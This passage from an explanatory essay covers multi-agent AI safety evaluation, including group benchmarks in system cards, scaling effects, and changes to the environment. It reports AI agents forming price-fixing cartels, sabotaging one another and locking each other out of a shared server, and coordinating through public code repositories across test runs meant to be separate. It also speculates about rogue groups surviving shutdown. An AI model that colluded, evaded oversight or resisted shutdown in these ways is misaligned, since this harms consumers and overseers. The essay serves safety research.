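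But the improvement didn't hold everywhere. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that in other business simulations, Opus 4.8 still formed price-fixing cartels in 4 of 12 runs, and Fable 5 formed them in 9 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to form cartels, a difference at least this large would occur about 10% of the time. Andon Labs suggests the difference may be because Fable 5 interacted with other agents much more. It may have had more opportunities to collude, rather than being more likely to take each one.

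Sharing a model does not guarantee that agents will cooperate, either. Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but everyone does worse if they all do it. The agents could communicate, but they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed each other at the same time.

### What system cards test in groups

Anderson argues that current evaluations miss both what groups can do and what they tend to do. A single-agent test might bring out bad behaviour in one agent, but it can't show how that behaviour would develop in a swarm. In system cards, which developers publish to describe a new model's abilities and safety tests, Anderson found only two exceptions: Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests of group ability in the card for Claude Opus 5.

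Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 compares single agents with two kinds of group. In the first, five or ten agents all see the full task and can message each other, and one of them is responsible for coordination. In the second, a lead agent can start any number of subagents, which see only the instructions it gives them.

On the web-search benchmark BrowseComp, the team of ten scored 93.6%, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Teams of five were 5.6 times as fast as a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens, and teams of ten were 5.9 times as fast, so doubling the team saved little more time. Anthropic calculated these speeds from token counts and the time spent using tools, to exclude delays caused by busy servers.

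The other benchmark, ProgramBench, requires agents to rebuild a program from its documentation and a compiled copy. A team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent needed. The lead agent with subagents was slower than the team of five for most of the test but finished with the highest score. On both benchmarks, groups saved time by using more tokens.

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, had already reported a BrowseComp score of 86.57% for a group of agents, compared with 83.73% for the best single agent. Anderson's list is therefore incomplete, but this test also measured how well a group works, not whether it behaves safely.

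The distinction matters because a BrowseComp score would look the same whether the agents kept to their instructions or pressured one another into ignoring them. The Opus 5 card's long alignment assessment covers honesty, cooperation with misuse and attempts to evade safeguards, but none of its headings refers to a group of agents. Some of these tests may still be relevant, since an agent that refuses to deceive a user may also be less willing to deceive a teammate.

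In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk as very low. In its later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to low, because incidents involving models in cyber-security tests had made it less certain. A planned test would have been a better way to discover such behaviour than an incident, though nobody knows whether a group test would have revealed it.

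Anthropic's experiments could fill part of the gap. In a system card, Anthropic could report how often copies of the new model settle a conflict by force, how long this takes and how much damage they do first. It could also report how far prices stay above cost when the agents act as sellers. A truce rate of 98% over 120 episodes is fairly precise for that situation, since the true rate probably lies between about 94% and just under 100%.

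### Changing the environment

Developers can also try to make a group safer by changing the conditions in which agents interact. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, illustrate this with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while ten continue and come home with a full catch. If nobody penalises the ten, more captains may ignore the next warning, even though most began with good intentions.

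Bariach and Law use "unruly swarms" for populations whose behaviour can't be predicted from the alignment of each agent. They agree that safer agents generally make a safer environment, but they want developers to invest as seriously in the rules and incentives agents face. Agents mostly lack the laws, reputations and social norms that make restraint worthwhile for people, and some of the agents they meet will have different values or harmful instructions.

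Anthropic's conflict experiment didn't test the problem the essay raises, because all three agents in each episode ran on the same model. Mythos 5 may make peace easily with copies of itself but do worse against an agent that keeps using force. Researchers could test this by replacing one of the three agents with an older model. If the truce rate fell sharply, good judgement in most of the agents would not be enough to keep the group peaceful.

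Some changes to the environment are simple. On the shared server, an administrator could prevent agents from locking one another out and require a person's approval before anyone replaces the program. The agents might still disagree, but they couldn't use these methods to get their way. Similarly, in one of the experiments behind MAMUBench, agents made fewer bad bookings once the system forced them to read their messages before booking.

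Pricing is harder to fix this way. Hiding the public listings would make it harder for sellers to match each other's prices, but buyers need those listings to compare prices. A regulator could instead look for prices that stay high after costs fall, which requires data on the whole market. Environmental rules also need someone with authority over the shared space. This is realistic for a company that runs its own swarm, but much less so for agents from many companies that meet on the open internet.

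### Why a small test may not predict a large run

Developers who test groups have to choose how many agents to use, for how long and in what setting, and each choice can change the result. In Anthropic's experiment where swarms built a game, agents merged a smaller share of their code changes as the swarm grew from 10 to 80 agents. The share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a test with ten agents would have made these models look much better at working together than they were in a large swarm.

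Bad behaviour can also become self-sustaining once a group is large enough. Suppose an agent that sees a teammate take a forbidden shortcut has a 10% chance of copying it. If two others can see each agent's work, each offender leads to an average of 0.2 new ones, and the shortcut soon dies out. If thirty others can see it, each offender leads to an average of three, those three lead to about nine, and the shortcut can spread through a large swarm, even though each agent's tendency to copy is the same. The threshold here is ten observers per agent, which a test with three agents could never reach.

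Small tests can miss rare events as well. Three agents working for four hours in each of 120 episodes provide 1,440 agent-hours. If an agent starts something harmful about once every 10,000 hours, the whole experiment has only about a 13% chance of including a case. A swarm of 1,000 agents running for five days produces 120,000 agent-hours, so it would contain about twelve cases. If other agents copy what they see, one case may be enough to cause serious harm.

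Duration also matters in other ways. Most of the conflicts between Opus 4.8 or Mythos agents ended within two hours, so a much shorter test might have recorded the sabotage and missed the truces. The sellers in the pricing example have more reason to keep prices high when they expect more rounds. Anderson also expects the rogue groups that survive shutdown attempts to be the more persistent and secretive. That is speculative, but a test that starts every group afresh wouldn't detect this effect.

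The setting may be the hardest part to reproduce in a test. Mythos 5 had the best record in the conflict experiment, yet Anderson cites a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos 5 agents used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs that were meant to be separate. The same willingness to coordinate with other agents could help in one setting and cause trouble in the other. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* are more realistic than a short game because they follow agents that run continuously, with their own email accounts, permanent storage and a shared chat server. Such studies can reveal unexpected failures, but they are harder to repeat and compare.

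Hammond and colleagues therefore call for research into how well tests match real deployments. For a research swarm, developers could test groups of 5, 20 and 80 agents and measure how the rates of copying, conflict and rule-breaking change with group size. If a rate rises with each step, they shouldn't assume it will level off at 1,000 agents. They could then enlarge the real swarm in stages, with limits on what the agents can damage, and compare the results at each stage with predictions based on the tests.

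Supporters of the individual approach can reasonably reply that group tests cannot cover every group size and setting, so agents need judgement that works in untested situations. But tests of that judgement cannot cover every situation either. An agent may behave well alone because it has not yet faced a rival, a cartel it could join, or a thousand peers that have already decided to go ahead with a plan.
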